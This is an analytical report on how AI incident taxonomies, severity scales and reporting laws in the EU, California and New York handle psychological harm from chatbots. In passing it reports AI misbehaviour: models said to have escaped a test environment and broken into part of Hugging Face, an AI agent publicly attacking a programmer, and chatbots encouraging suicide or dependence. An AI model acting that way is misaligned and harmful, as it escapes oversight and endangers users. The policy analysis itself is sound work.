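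The impacts include distress, feeling unsupported, feeling discriminated against, thinking worse of oneself, and withdrawing from other people. One participant asked a chatbot for support with obsessive-compulsive disorder and felt guilty, stigmatized and "very alone" after it explained possible reasons for the condition. This resembles humiliation, but there was no audience or fake image, and a journalist would be unlikely to report anything in the reply.

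The same chatbot behaviour can affect people differently depending on their personal context. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with fictional users based on the survey answers. "John" is restless but coping. When a chatbot gives him a harmful suggestion about expressing his anger, he starts to doubt whether the chatbot is reliable. "Leah" is already struggling with her body image, and a chatbot's advice to "regain discipline" leads to physical harm. A coder who recorded only "harmful suggestion" for both would miss that one case led to lost trust and the other to physical harm.

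Even a refusal can cause distress. One participant asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the chatbot declined to help without properly explaining why. An incident editor might see only a cautious chatbot in that exchange and miss the harm.

About half of the episodes in the survey interfered with people's daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34 percent of episodes, a few weeks in 28 percent, and up to a year or more in 8 percent. These details help separate passing distress from impaired functioning, which a category name alone can't do.

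These figures don't measure how common such harm is, because the researchers recruited only people who had already had a bad experience. They also relied on participants to judge what the chatbot had caused. The survey covered adult users in the United States, so it provides no evidence about pupils shown in fake images that other people made.

One of the 21 impacts is "erosion of trust", which here means losing trust in the chatbot. One participant decided that AI advice was untrustworthy after a chatbot told them to call the police on their mother following an argument. The episode may have upset the participant, but their distrust was arguably justified.

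In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out roughly 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. The model then built a taxonomy from the posts without starting from an existing one. About 14 percent of the posts fell under psychological distress and emotional harm, which has subcategories for dependency, anxiety, severe mental health crises, and grief over the loss of an AI companion.

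Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this grief in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. It accounted for about 8,500 posts, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and February 2026, when it permanently retired the model. The designers of expert taxonomies had presumably thought more about how using a chatbot might affect people than about how losing it might.

The 14 percent figure should be treated with some caution because, in a check of 50 posts that the model had selected, about three in ten were not really about AI harm. The researchers also included hypothetical worries about AI if the writer expressed anxiety, dread or distress, so someone frightened by predictions about AI could be counted alongside someone whose companion app had made them isolated. A further 45 percent of posts fell under user frustration, which often overlapped with other harms,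 and the line between frustration and distress is not obvious.

This taxonomy has no separate category for lost public trust, perhaps because more than 70 percent of the posts concerned harm to the person writing.

The table below compares how the taxonomies classify the two kinds of case above, as well as public doubt about genuine recordings. Where the researchers did not publish a coding for a case, the table gives the closest fit under their definitions.

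| Taxonomy | Fake nudes of pupils | Suicide after months with a chatbot | Doubt about genuine recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and Frase, 2023 version for AIID | Perhaps detrimental content | Physical injury, which includes death | No specific label |
| Li and colleagues | Psychological: sexualization | Physical: loss of life, with room for a second label | Informational: erosion of trust |
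| Jiao and colleagues | Dignity: sexualization | Physical: loss of life | Misinformation: erosion of trust, a label they never used |
| Chandra and colleagues | Outside the survey | Outside the survey | Outside the survey |
| Rowe and colleagues | Misleading content: deepfake abuse | Psychological: severe crises and self-harm | No specific label |

### Finer categories and coder agreement

The obvious way to fix an overly broad psychological category is to divide it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which covers relationships with AI companions, has separate labels for distress, harm to a user's self-image and loss of independence. With these labels, a user who has come to feel worthless would be counted separately from one who has given up a life apart from the companion. MIT has taken the simpler step of adding a psychological category to its incident tracker.

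Adding labels can also scatter related harms across a taxonomy. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) presents HARM66+, a detailed scheme that puts "Reputational and Trust Harm", "Collapse of Epistemic Trust" and "Loss of Trust and Social Standing" in different branches, all outside the branch for psychological and cognitive harm. There are good reasons to separate these harms, but an analyst who wants a total for lost trust has to find the relevant entries and decide which ones to count together.

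Each new boundary is also something for coders to disagree about. Jiao and colleagues tested this by having two people label the same 150 incidents separately. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that coders will sometimes agree by luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the broad harm categories it was 0.73, so the coders disagreed 27 percent as often as chance would predict. If the sample had the same mix of categories as the full collection, random labels would have differed about 71 percent of the time, and the coders chose different categories for roughly one incident in five.

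By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues resolved the disagreements by discussion, which gave every incident a single final label. A single label is useful for counting, but anyone who sees only that label can't tell an obvious case from one the coders argued over.

The 0.73 agreement figure applies to broad categories such as psychological harm. Jiao and colleagues did not report agreement on the finer types, so it is unclear how reliably coders could separate emotional distress from exposure to toxic content, for example. A few doubtful decisions change the total for a small category much more than for a large one. If Li and colleagues had relabelled three borderline cases as emotional distress, the total for that category would have risen from five to eight, an increase of 60 percent. Three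 more impersonation cases would have raised that category's total of 108 by less than 3 percent.

Jiao and colleagues also flagged incidents whose reports didn't confirm that harm had occurred. Agreement on this flag was only 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. This gives some support to CSET's decision to stop separating actual from potential intangible harm, although the flag also covered physical harm.

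Rowe and colleagues had two researchers judge whether all, some or none of the language model's labels for each of 60 posts were correct. The two agreed on 71.7 percent of the posts, or 0.645 after correcting for chance. That score can't be compared directly with the 0.73, because the researchers were judging labels the model had already chosen. Rowe and colleagues attributed the modest agreement to vague posts and harms with unclear boundaries.

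High agreement between coders does not make a category valid. Two coders could agree every time that fake nudes belong under dignity, but their count would not measure how many victims were distressed. Coders may also disagree about distress because the report is ambiguous, and forcing them to agree would then only hide the uncertainty.

A better design would keep a few broad categories for totals and add separate fields for what someone or something did, how the victim's mental state or functioning changed, and the final outcome. Coders could then record both the boy's death and the months before it, and they could record the fake images without choosing between dignity and distress. They would also need an "unknown" option for the victim's mental state, distinct from "no harm". "Unknown" would probably be the most common entry, because most incidents are drawn from news reports.

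## How severity is scored when there is no injury or financial loss

A category such as "psychological" covers both a few hours of distress and a psychotic breakdown. To tell them apart, an incident database needs a severity scale, a ranked set of levels for how bad a harm was. Most scales for AI incidents define their levels by deaths, injuries and financial loss, so it is often unclear where distress fits.

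### The OECD's form and its news monitor

The reporting form by Perset and colleagues has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, including harm type and severity. The choices for severity are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". Someone reporting a fake nude image of a pupil would probably tick "psychological" and "reputational" for harm type, and then have to decide whether the incident was serious.

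Perset and Aranda define an incident as serious if, among other things, it leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health. Health includes mental health, so a pupil's depression could qualify, but each jurisdiction may decide what "serious" means. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Its effects can be widespread and long-lasting. Public doubt about whether genuine recordings are real might fit this description, but only if it first counts as a serious incident.

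Reporters can quantify the harm in an optional field, where the choices are economic losses, death, injury, number of affected stakeholders, compensation and "other". For the pupil, they could enter one affected person, any compensation she received and, under "other", the six weeks of school she missed. The missed weeks are probably the most useful figure, but free text is hard to add up across reports.

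The OECD's news monitor, AIM, records severity in even less detail. Perset and colleagues describe its severity field as mostly about physical harm, with values including hazard, injury and death. A later AIM entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), has only the label "AI incident". It collects articles about dozens of cases of psychosis, several suicides and a murder, and the deaths alone should make it a serious incident under the OECD's own definition. The same label covers both the murder and the case, reported in one of the articles, of a man who became anxious and less able to socialise after growing dependent on the chatbot DeepSeek.

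### From CSET's first scale to MIT's

CSET's coders rated the overall severity of incidents under the first edition of their taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database still displays. Harm was "moderate" if people were injured but not killed, or if their financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties were materially affected, and near misses also counted. None of the severity definitions mentions state of mind, although psychological harm was the second most common harm type, so a coder had to decide whether terror was an injury, a damaged social interest or a "minor inconvenience". The coders rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 as unclear.

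CSET's 2023 framework left severity to later versions. The MIT AI Incident Tracker scores it on a five-level scale for ten types of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 AIID incidents. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, gives the wording of the scale for all ten types, three of which are below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content |
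|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or moderately offensive content |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Highly offensive content, up to harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment, up to incitement to violence affecting thousands |
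| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Large coordinated attacks, up to mass radicalisation |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Societal breakdown, up to a global collapse of truth and trust |

The first two columns are fairly easy to apply. The third is harder because, like CSET's label "detrimental content", it describes the material more than its effect. A fake nude of one pupil is targeted harassment, which suggests level 3, but it is unclear whether level 3 also requires the harassment to affect thousands of people. Trust appears only at level 5, so the column has no level for a public that has become slightly less sure of what it sees.

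According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, MIT has since added categories for psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Severity in the psychological category also ranges from negligible to catastrophic. Deaths and financial losses can't define these levels, so a usable definition has to weigh how badly people suffer against how many do. For example, it has to specify whether one person's psychosis ranks above slight anxiety in a thousand people. Even a good definition would miss harm that builds up across many incidents.

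"Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A psychological score of 1 could therefore mean that the victim was briefly upset, that nobody was upset, or that no journalist asked about psychological harm.

### How reliable the scores are

A language model assigns the tracker's scores. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the original version of the tool, which worked in two steps. The model first summarised the reports on an incident and listed the harms in each category. It then rated each harm using only that list, because commentary in the reports had led to errors. This makes sense for a financial loss, where the list would contain the amount. It may work less well for distress, because the list might reduce a victim's detailed account to a single word.

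Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. These differences were more common in qualitative categories, which depend on how a report is worded, than in categories with numbers. Psychological harm was not yet a category, but it would presumably be among the harder ones to rate.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal pilot. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of 10 incidents on 10 types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, like Krippendorff's alpha. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

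The reviewers' agreement on severity had a kappa of 0.31, conventionally rated only "fair". Jiao and colleagues' coders reached 0.73 on broad harm categories. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that people agree more easily on the kind of harm than on its severity. The low score may be partly an artefact, because most incidents cause no harm in most categories, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the ratings are the same.

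Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This supports using a model to save time, but the reviewers' agreement with each other is a low standard to meet. The pilot covered only ten types of harm, and the tracker's data from the same month had no psychological ratings, so the result may not hold for the new category.

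*MHSafeEval* (2026), a set of safety tests for chatbots that act as counsellors, uses a language model to rate the harm in counselling dialogues from 1 to 5. Human annotators judged 100 of the rated dialogues, but their judgments were used only to check whether they and the model agreed that a dialogue was harmful, which for the model meant a score of 2 or more. They agreed on 78 to 87 percent of dialogues, but chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 64 to 80 percent, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The check also couldn't show whether the model can tell a 3 from a 4, which a severity scale needs it to do.

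### Why the levels can't be added up

The five levels are ordinal, so they rank incidents by severity but do not measure how far apart the levels are. The scale does not imply that level 4 is twice as bad as level 2, or that two incidents at level 2 equal one at level 4. An average severity of 2.3 therefore has no clear meaning, and the scores of a million level 1 cases cannot be added up to measure their total harm.

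In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) tried to rank the tracker's original ten categories without treating the severity levels as quantities. They used 1,498 incidents, each rated separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. One of their measures tracks how far a category's ratings skew towards the upper levels. For direct harm, toxic or malicious content came first and environmental damage last.

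Their main measure is a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five levels. The ranking almost reverses, with environmental damage first and malicious content last. This is probably because the index is highest when all incidents are at one level, and nearly every incident received the same low rating for environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, but they also suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination. On this evidence, that would be a poor way to set priorities, because malicious content, arguably the closest of the ten categories to psychological harm, would come last even though its direct ratings lean furthest towards the severe end.

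### Ways to put a size on distress

To add up mild harms, an analyst needs a scale that shows how much worse one harm is than another, not just which is worse. Health economists, welfare economists and courts have each developed one.

**Disability weights.** A disability weight expresses how much health a condition takes away, from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The weights in the Global Burden of Disease study, an international estimate of ill health, come from surveys that describe two people and ask which is healthier. Mild anxiety disorder has a weight of 0.030, moderate 0.133 and severe 0.523. The calculation for a harm that kills nobody is

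healthy life years lost = people affected × disability weight × duration in years.

This method works for a chatbot user who develops depression. But only diagnosable conditions have weights, so someone who is upset without having a disorder counts as fully healthy, and a million such people add nothing to the total. Humiliation counts only if it leads to a condition that has a weight.

Another way to count healthy years starts from patients' answers to a questionnaire. The most common one, EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In its five-level version, the smallest step is from "not" to "slightly" anxious or depressed, so a smaller change in one person is not recorded. In a large sample, such a change might still move some people from "not" to "slightly". The questionnaire also covers only the day people fill it in, so it can miss an upset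 that has already passed.

A **wellbeing-adjusted life year** (WELLBY) is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. British government guidance from 2021 values it at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. A loss counts even if nobody is ill, so the unit can include loneliness and loss of face. Small changes are hard to detect. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of finding a difference of 0.1 points. Life satisfaction can also miss a harm entirely, as when someone who uses a companion chatbot is content without his friends.

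**Willingness to pay.** Economists can ask people what they would pay to avoid a harm, or what compensation they would accept for it. The answers tend to be unreliable for small or widespread harms. When Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked Americans what they would pay to stop birds dying in oil ponds, the average was about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. People asked about mild distress could easily give a similar stock answer, which analysts would then multiply by millions of users. Answers depend on income too, so the same distress appears smaller in a poor person. A user who is dependent on a harmful app might even pay to keep it. A pupil shown in a fake nude may refuse to name a price, in which case analysts often drop her answer from the data.

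**Court awards.** The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to compensation for non-material damage, including distress. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian man who felt upset and exposed after the postal service inferred his political leanings. It ruled that claimants must prove damage as well as a breach of the law, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that about €100 could be adequate for Facebook users whose only damage was losing control of their data.

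These rulings are unusual in allowing compensation for mild harm. Awards of €100 to a million people would total €100 million, but few people sue over €100. The law covers only harm caused by a breach of data protection rules, and a chatbot may make its users lonelier without breaking those rules. Awards are round figures that depend on national custom, so they are weak evidence of how much anyone suffered.

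### A worked example

Suppose that an update to a chatbot leaves a million users slightly more anxious for one month. No disability weight exists for "slightly more anxious", so assume a tenth of the weight for mild anxiety disorder, or 0.003. The loss is

1,000,000 × 0.003 × 1/12 = 250 healthy life years.

Someone who dies at 20 instead of living in good health until 80 loses 60 healthy years. The update would then have done about as much harm as four such deaths. The table shows how this estimate changes if the assumed loss per person is ten times smaller or larger.

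| Assumed loss per person | Healthy life years lost | Equivalent deaths at age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 25 | Less than half of one |
| 0.003 | 250 | About 4 |
| 0.03 | 2,500 | About 42 |

The largest figure treats every affected user as if they had mild anxiety disorder, which is probably too much. Choosing between 0.003 and 0.0003 is harder. The company could count the affected users from its logs, and a follow-up survey could estimate how long the anxiety lasted. If it lasted only a day, the middle total would fall from 250 to about 8. But better data on the number of users and the duration would not narrow the hundredfold range in the table.

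Using a different unit still requires guessing how much each user was affected. If each user lost a tenth of a point of life satisfaction for the month, the total would be about 8,300 WELLBYs, worth about £108 million. If each lost a hundredth of a point, the total would be worth £10.8 million. A flat court award of €100 per user would avoid the guess, but the total would be the same whether the anxiety lasted a day or a year.

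It is often more useful to run the calculation backwards and find how large the average loss must be to justify a fix. If the staff time needed to fix the update could save 100 healthy life years elsewhere, the fix is worth making when the average loss per user exceeds 0.0012, or 4 percent of the weight for mild anxiety disorder. People who cannot agree on the exact loss may still agree on whether it exceeds this threshold.

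### Whether humiliation belongs on a common scale

All these methods require distress to be measured in the same unit as injury or money. Mylius doesn't assume this is possible on the MIT scale, or claim that level 3 in one category equals level 3 in another. This caution is justified because treating the levels as equal would give inconsistent values for human harm. At the upper limits of level 3, 99 casualties would equal $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. At the upper limits of level 4, a million deaths would equal $10 billion, or $10,000 per death.

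In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. MIT FutureTech explains that the experts spread 100 points over five severity levels for each risk. If a risk could cause several types of harm, they were instructed to use the highest level, which meant treating the levels as comparable across types of harm. The scale had no psychological category at the time, so an expert worried about dependence on chatbots had to express that concern through another type of harm.

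Many people object to such comparisons on principle, and humiliation is a strong example in their favour. A pupil whose classmates share a fake nude of her has been wronged as well as upset, and the wrong is no smaller if she is resilient. Putting a price on that wrong may also lead a company to treat a prohibition as a fee it can budget for. And once every loss is measured in the same unit, enough mild upsets will outweigh a death, as in the example above, though some philosophers think no number of trivial harms should.

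The usual argument for giving such harms a weight is that a harm without one is often counted as zero. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. Distress and violated dignity did not fit the paper's severity descriptions, and the psychological cases stayed below the top levels. The researchers accept that treating death, distress and lost dignity as comparable on a shared numerical scale is a value judgement. They also point out that threshold-based rules suit harms that are easy to count, such as casualties and property damage, better than diffuse or cumulative harms.

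A number may sometimes be worse than a blank, although the reply is persuasive about what happens to blanks in a table. An official who might have asked about a blank entry may read "25 healthy life years" and conclude that someone has dealt with the matter.

How much the weights matter depends on the decision. A government doesn't need a disability weight for humiliation to ban apps that make nude images of children, because the ban rests on the children's rights rather than a total. But a regulator with ten investigators and a hundred complaints will weigh distress against injury even if it doesn't write the weights down. Writing them down lets other people object to them. The number of people affected, the duration and the kind of effect should appear next to any converted total, so that someone who rejects the weight can still use the other information.

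## Which psychological harms must be reported by law

A severity threshold matters most when it determines what a company must legally report to the government. As of December 2026, the main reporting laws in the EU, California and New York focus on deaths, serious illness and catastrophes. None of them requires a company to report distress that falls short of illness, even if millions of users feel it. Of the duties already in force, only the EU's for the most capable AI models clearly covers serious harm to mental health.

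### High-risk systems in the EU

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must report serious incidents to a national authority. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, policing and credit decisions, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Companion chatbots are not listed as high-risk, so Article 73 does not require the providers of most of them to report even serious harm.

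Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

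The definition does not mention mental health, but in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), serious harm to health can include a "serious psychological disease", defined as one that impairs significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning. Depression that stops someone working would meet this test, but great distress would not if the person still gets to work. Someone who has dropped all their friends but has no diagnosis probably would not meet it either. A condition that requires hospital treatment also counts, which should cover many psychotic episodes and suicidal crises.

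A footnote in the draft adds that seriousness generally depends on the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. This might allow many milder cases to qualify as serious when counted together, but the Commission gives no example or number.

The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. That description fits a hiring tool that suddenly rejects every woman, but it fits dependence poorly, because a companion app that keeps someone talking for six hours may be performing as planned. Causation is less of an obstacle, because the Commission accepts a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm and doesn't require the provider to prove that the harm would not have happened without it.

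Humiliation might fit better under (c), as a violation of dignity or privacy, but the Commission would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with fundamental rights "on a large scale", so one pupil's humiliation would not qualify. Harm to the "collective interests of individuals" in several countries has a shorter reporting deadline of two days. The Commission's examples of such interests include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, which widespread doubt about genuine recordings could perhaps damage. The provider would still have to report that damage only if it also met the definition of a serious incident in (a) to (d).

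The Commission's guidance on serious incidents still appears to be a draft. The Commission intended to produce it during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists only the draft.

The duty has no practical effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The timetable does not postpone Article 73 by name, but Latvijas Banka gives the same dates for the start of incident reporting.

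### The most capable models in the EU

A separate duty already applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a legal category for the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

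Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the law. Signatories have 15 days to report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health. If a chatbot built on a signatory's model contributes to a user's psychotic breakdown, the signatory should therefore report it once it knows of the link. The code doesn't define serious mental harm, and the Commission's draft guidance excludes general-purpose models, so companies have to set the threshold themselves.

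Signatories also commit to looking for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports, social media and incident databases. This helps them find cases that become public, but does little to reveal slow declines that no journalist or database contributor has written up.

Enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In the most prominent disclosure so far, which did not concern psychological harm, OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into part of the AI platform Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If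 We're Lucky* that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. If it is doubtful that the law covers a break-in at another company's servers, it is unlikely to clearly cover a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement.

### Catastrophe laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done something on a short list, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

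Suppose that, over one year, 51 users killed themselves after the same chatbot encouraged them to. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the deaths didn't arise from a single incident and encouraging suicide is not on the list. Distress among millions of users is even further from the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's definitions. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's ordinary 15 days, or 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. It doesn't require them to report more kinds of harm than California does. Legislators in both states deliberately wrote these laws for disasters and dealt with chatbots' effects on users separately.

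### What companion-chatbot laws count

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot must refer users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person.

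From 1 July 2027, operators must also send an annual report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. It must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. It may not include personal information. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators already need to be counting crisis referrals.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm because it depends on how many cases an app detects. Suppose two apps each have 10,000 conversations a year in which a user mentions suicide. One detects 90% of them and reports 9,000 referrals, while the other detects 10% and reports 1,000. The second app appears nine times safer only because it misses more cases. A single user may also trigger dozens of referrals, and the law doesn't require the number of users, which is needed to calculate a rate. Nor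 does it require any record of what happened after a referral. The count also excludes dependence, isolation and grief over a withdrawn companion.

Still, SB 243 is the only one of these laws that requires routine statistics rather than reports only after a disaster. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human, but it doesn't require any statistics.

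| Law | What a company must report | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | No practical effect until December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, including serious mental harm | 2 to 15 days | In force |
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours | In force |
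| RAISE Act, New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| SB 243, California | Number of crisis referrals | Once a year | First reports due from July 2027 |

### Eight criteria tried on ten incidents

Lawmakers could lower these thresholds, but Gomez and colleagues found that the structure of the rules also matters. They compared AI laws with rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

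1. AI causation: did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Scope: do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Harm: what type of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
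6. Spread: does containing it require cooperation between countries?
7. Irreversibility: has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Near miss: did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

An incident is checked against the criteria in order and classified as "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the classification changed.

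| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed | Alert |
| Users of several companies' chatbots suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
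| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement | Discard |
| An army uses AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later attacks a school | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence runs influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

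The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, such as the espionage case. The psychological case was harder because nobody could tell from one conversation whether the user would have come to harm anyway, and each conversation fell below the severity threshold. The case was serious enough to escalate only under the fourth criterion, which groups incidents with a shared cause.

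This result is inconsistent. An incident that doesn't meet the conditions for immediate escalation must reach level 4 in at least one type of harm to be escalated. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping brought the psychological case to this threshold, but they also report that it scored no higher than level 3 in any category. It scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding categories together. Under a literal reading of the criteria, the case should not have been escalated. The Grok case has the same problem.

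Perhaps the researchers thought the total was obviously severe and overrode the scale. That would be sensible, but the success would then have depended on the assessors' judgement rather than the written criteria, and another team could follow those criteria and discard both cases.

The test was also easier than real life because the psychological case already grouped the affected people together. It relied partly on OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A regulator without such an estimate would first have to find these people individually and recognise that their problems had a common cause.

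### Four causes of under-detection

Gomez and colleagues say these difficulties arise because a reporting trigger needs a definition of the harm, and a definition is useless unless somebody has the data to apply it. They identify four features of current rules that cause regulators to miss incidents.

Most reporting requirements in the AI Act and SB 53 apply only after harm has happened. But a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox immediately. It is hard to imagine an equivalent rule for psychological harm, because worrying conversations are far more common than smallpox cases and are much weaker evidence of harm.

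SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding up related ones. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to treat repeated computer failures as one major incident if the failures happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the threshold. Firms must check for such groups every month.

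A similar rule could work for a faulty chatbot update, since every affected user has the same version and the company knows the release date. The rule would be harder to apply to loneliness. An overly agreeable chatbot might be the root cause of thousands of cases, or only something they have in common. Gomez and colleagues allow for technical, capability and contextual causes, each with its own time window, but if a cause is defined broadly enough, almost any two unhappy users could be counted as sharing it.

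A developer can't test whether an incident meets the threshold of "serious harm to a person's health", because it can't observe such harm in its data. SB 53 sets clear numerical thresholds, but they are so high that a data breach could cause documented psychological harm to 10,000 people and remain below both. DORA's thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption, are measurable and moderate, but clients and hours are much easier to count than cases of psychological harm.

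Reporting rules that treat every harm as an event work poorly for standing conditions, such as public doubt about genuine recordings, because there is no single incident to report. Standing conditions differ from hazards because the harm is already happening. A standing condition that meets a reporting trigger meets it every day, so regulators soon learn to ignore the reports, while one that doesn't meet the trigger is never reported to them.

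Gomez and colleagues also suggest raising the severity score when the people affected are especially vulnerable, though none of the severity scales they examined does this. For example, a reply that reinforces a delusion is more dangerous to someone with a history of psychosis. Some companies already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness.

### Reporting changes in a rate

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring a rate continuously and reporting abnormal changes in it. Financial firms do this with fraud. Some fraud happens every day, so a firm does not raise an alarm over each stolen card, but it does when losses rise beyond a set tolerance. The proposal has three steps:

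1. Agree on categories of harm, so that companies count the same thing.
2. Replace occasional research reports with continuous monitoring.
3. Set a baseline and require a report when the rate jumps, keeps rising for a set period or crosses a fixed limit.

This is the most promising idea in the paper because it suits diffuse harm, which appears in totals. It would also let regulators check, for example, whether a new model had made the harm worse.

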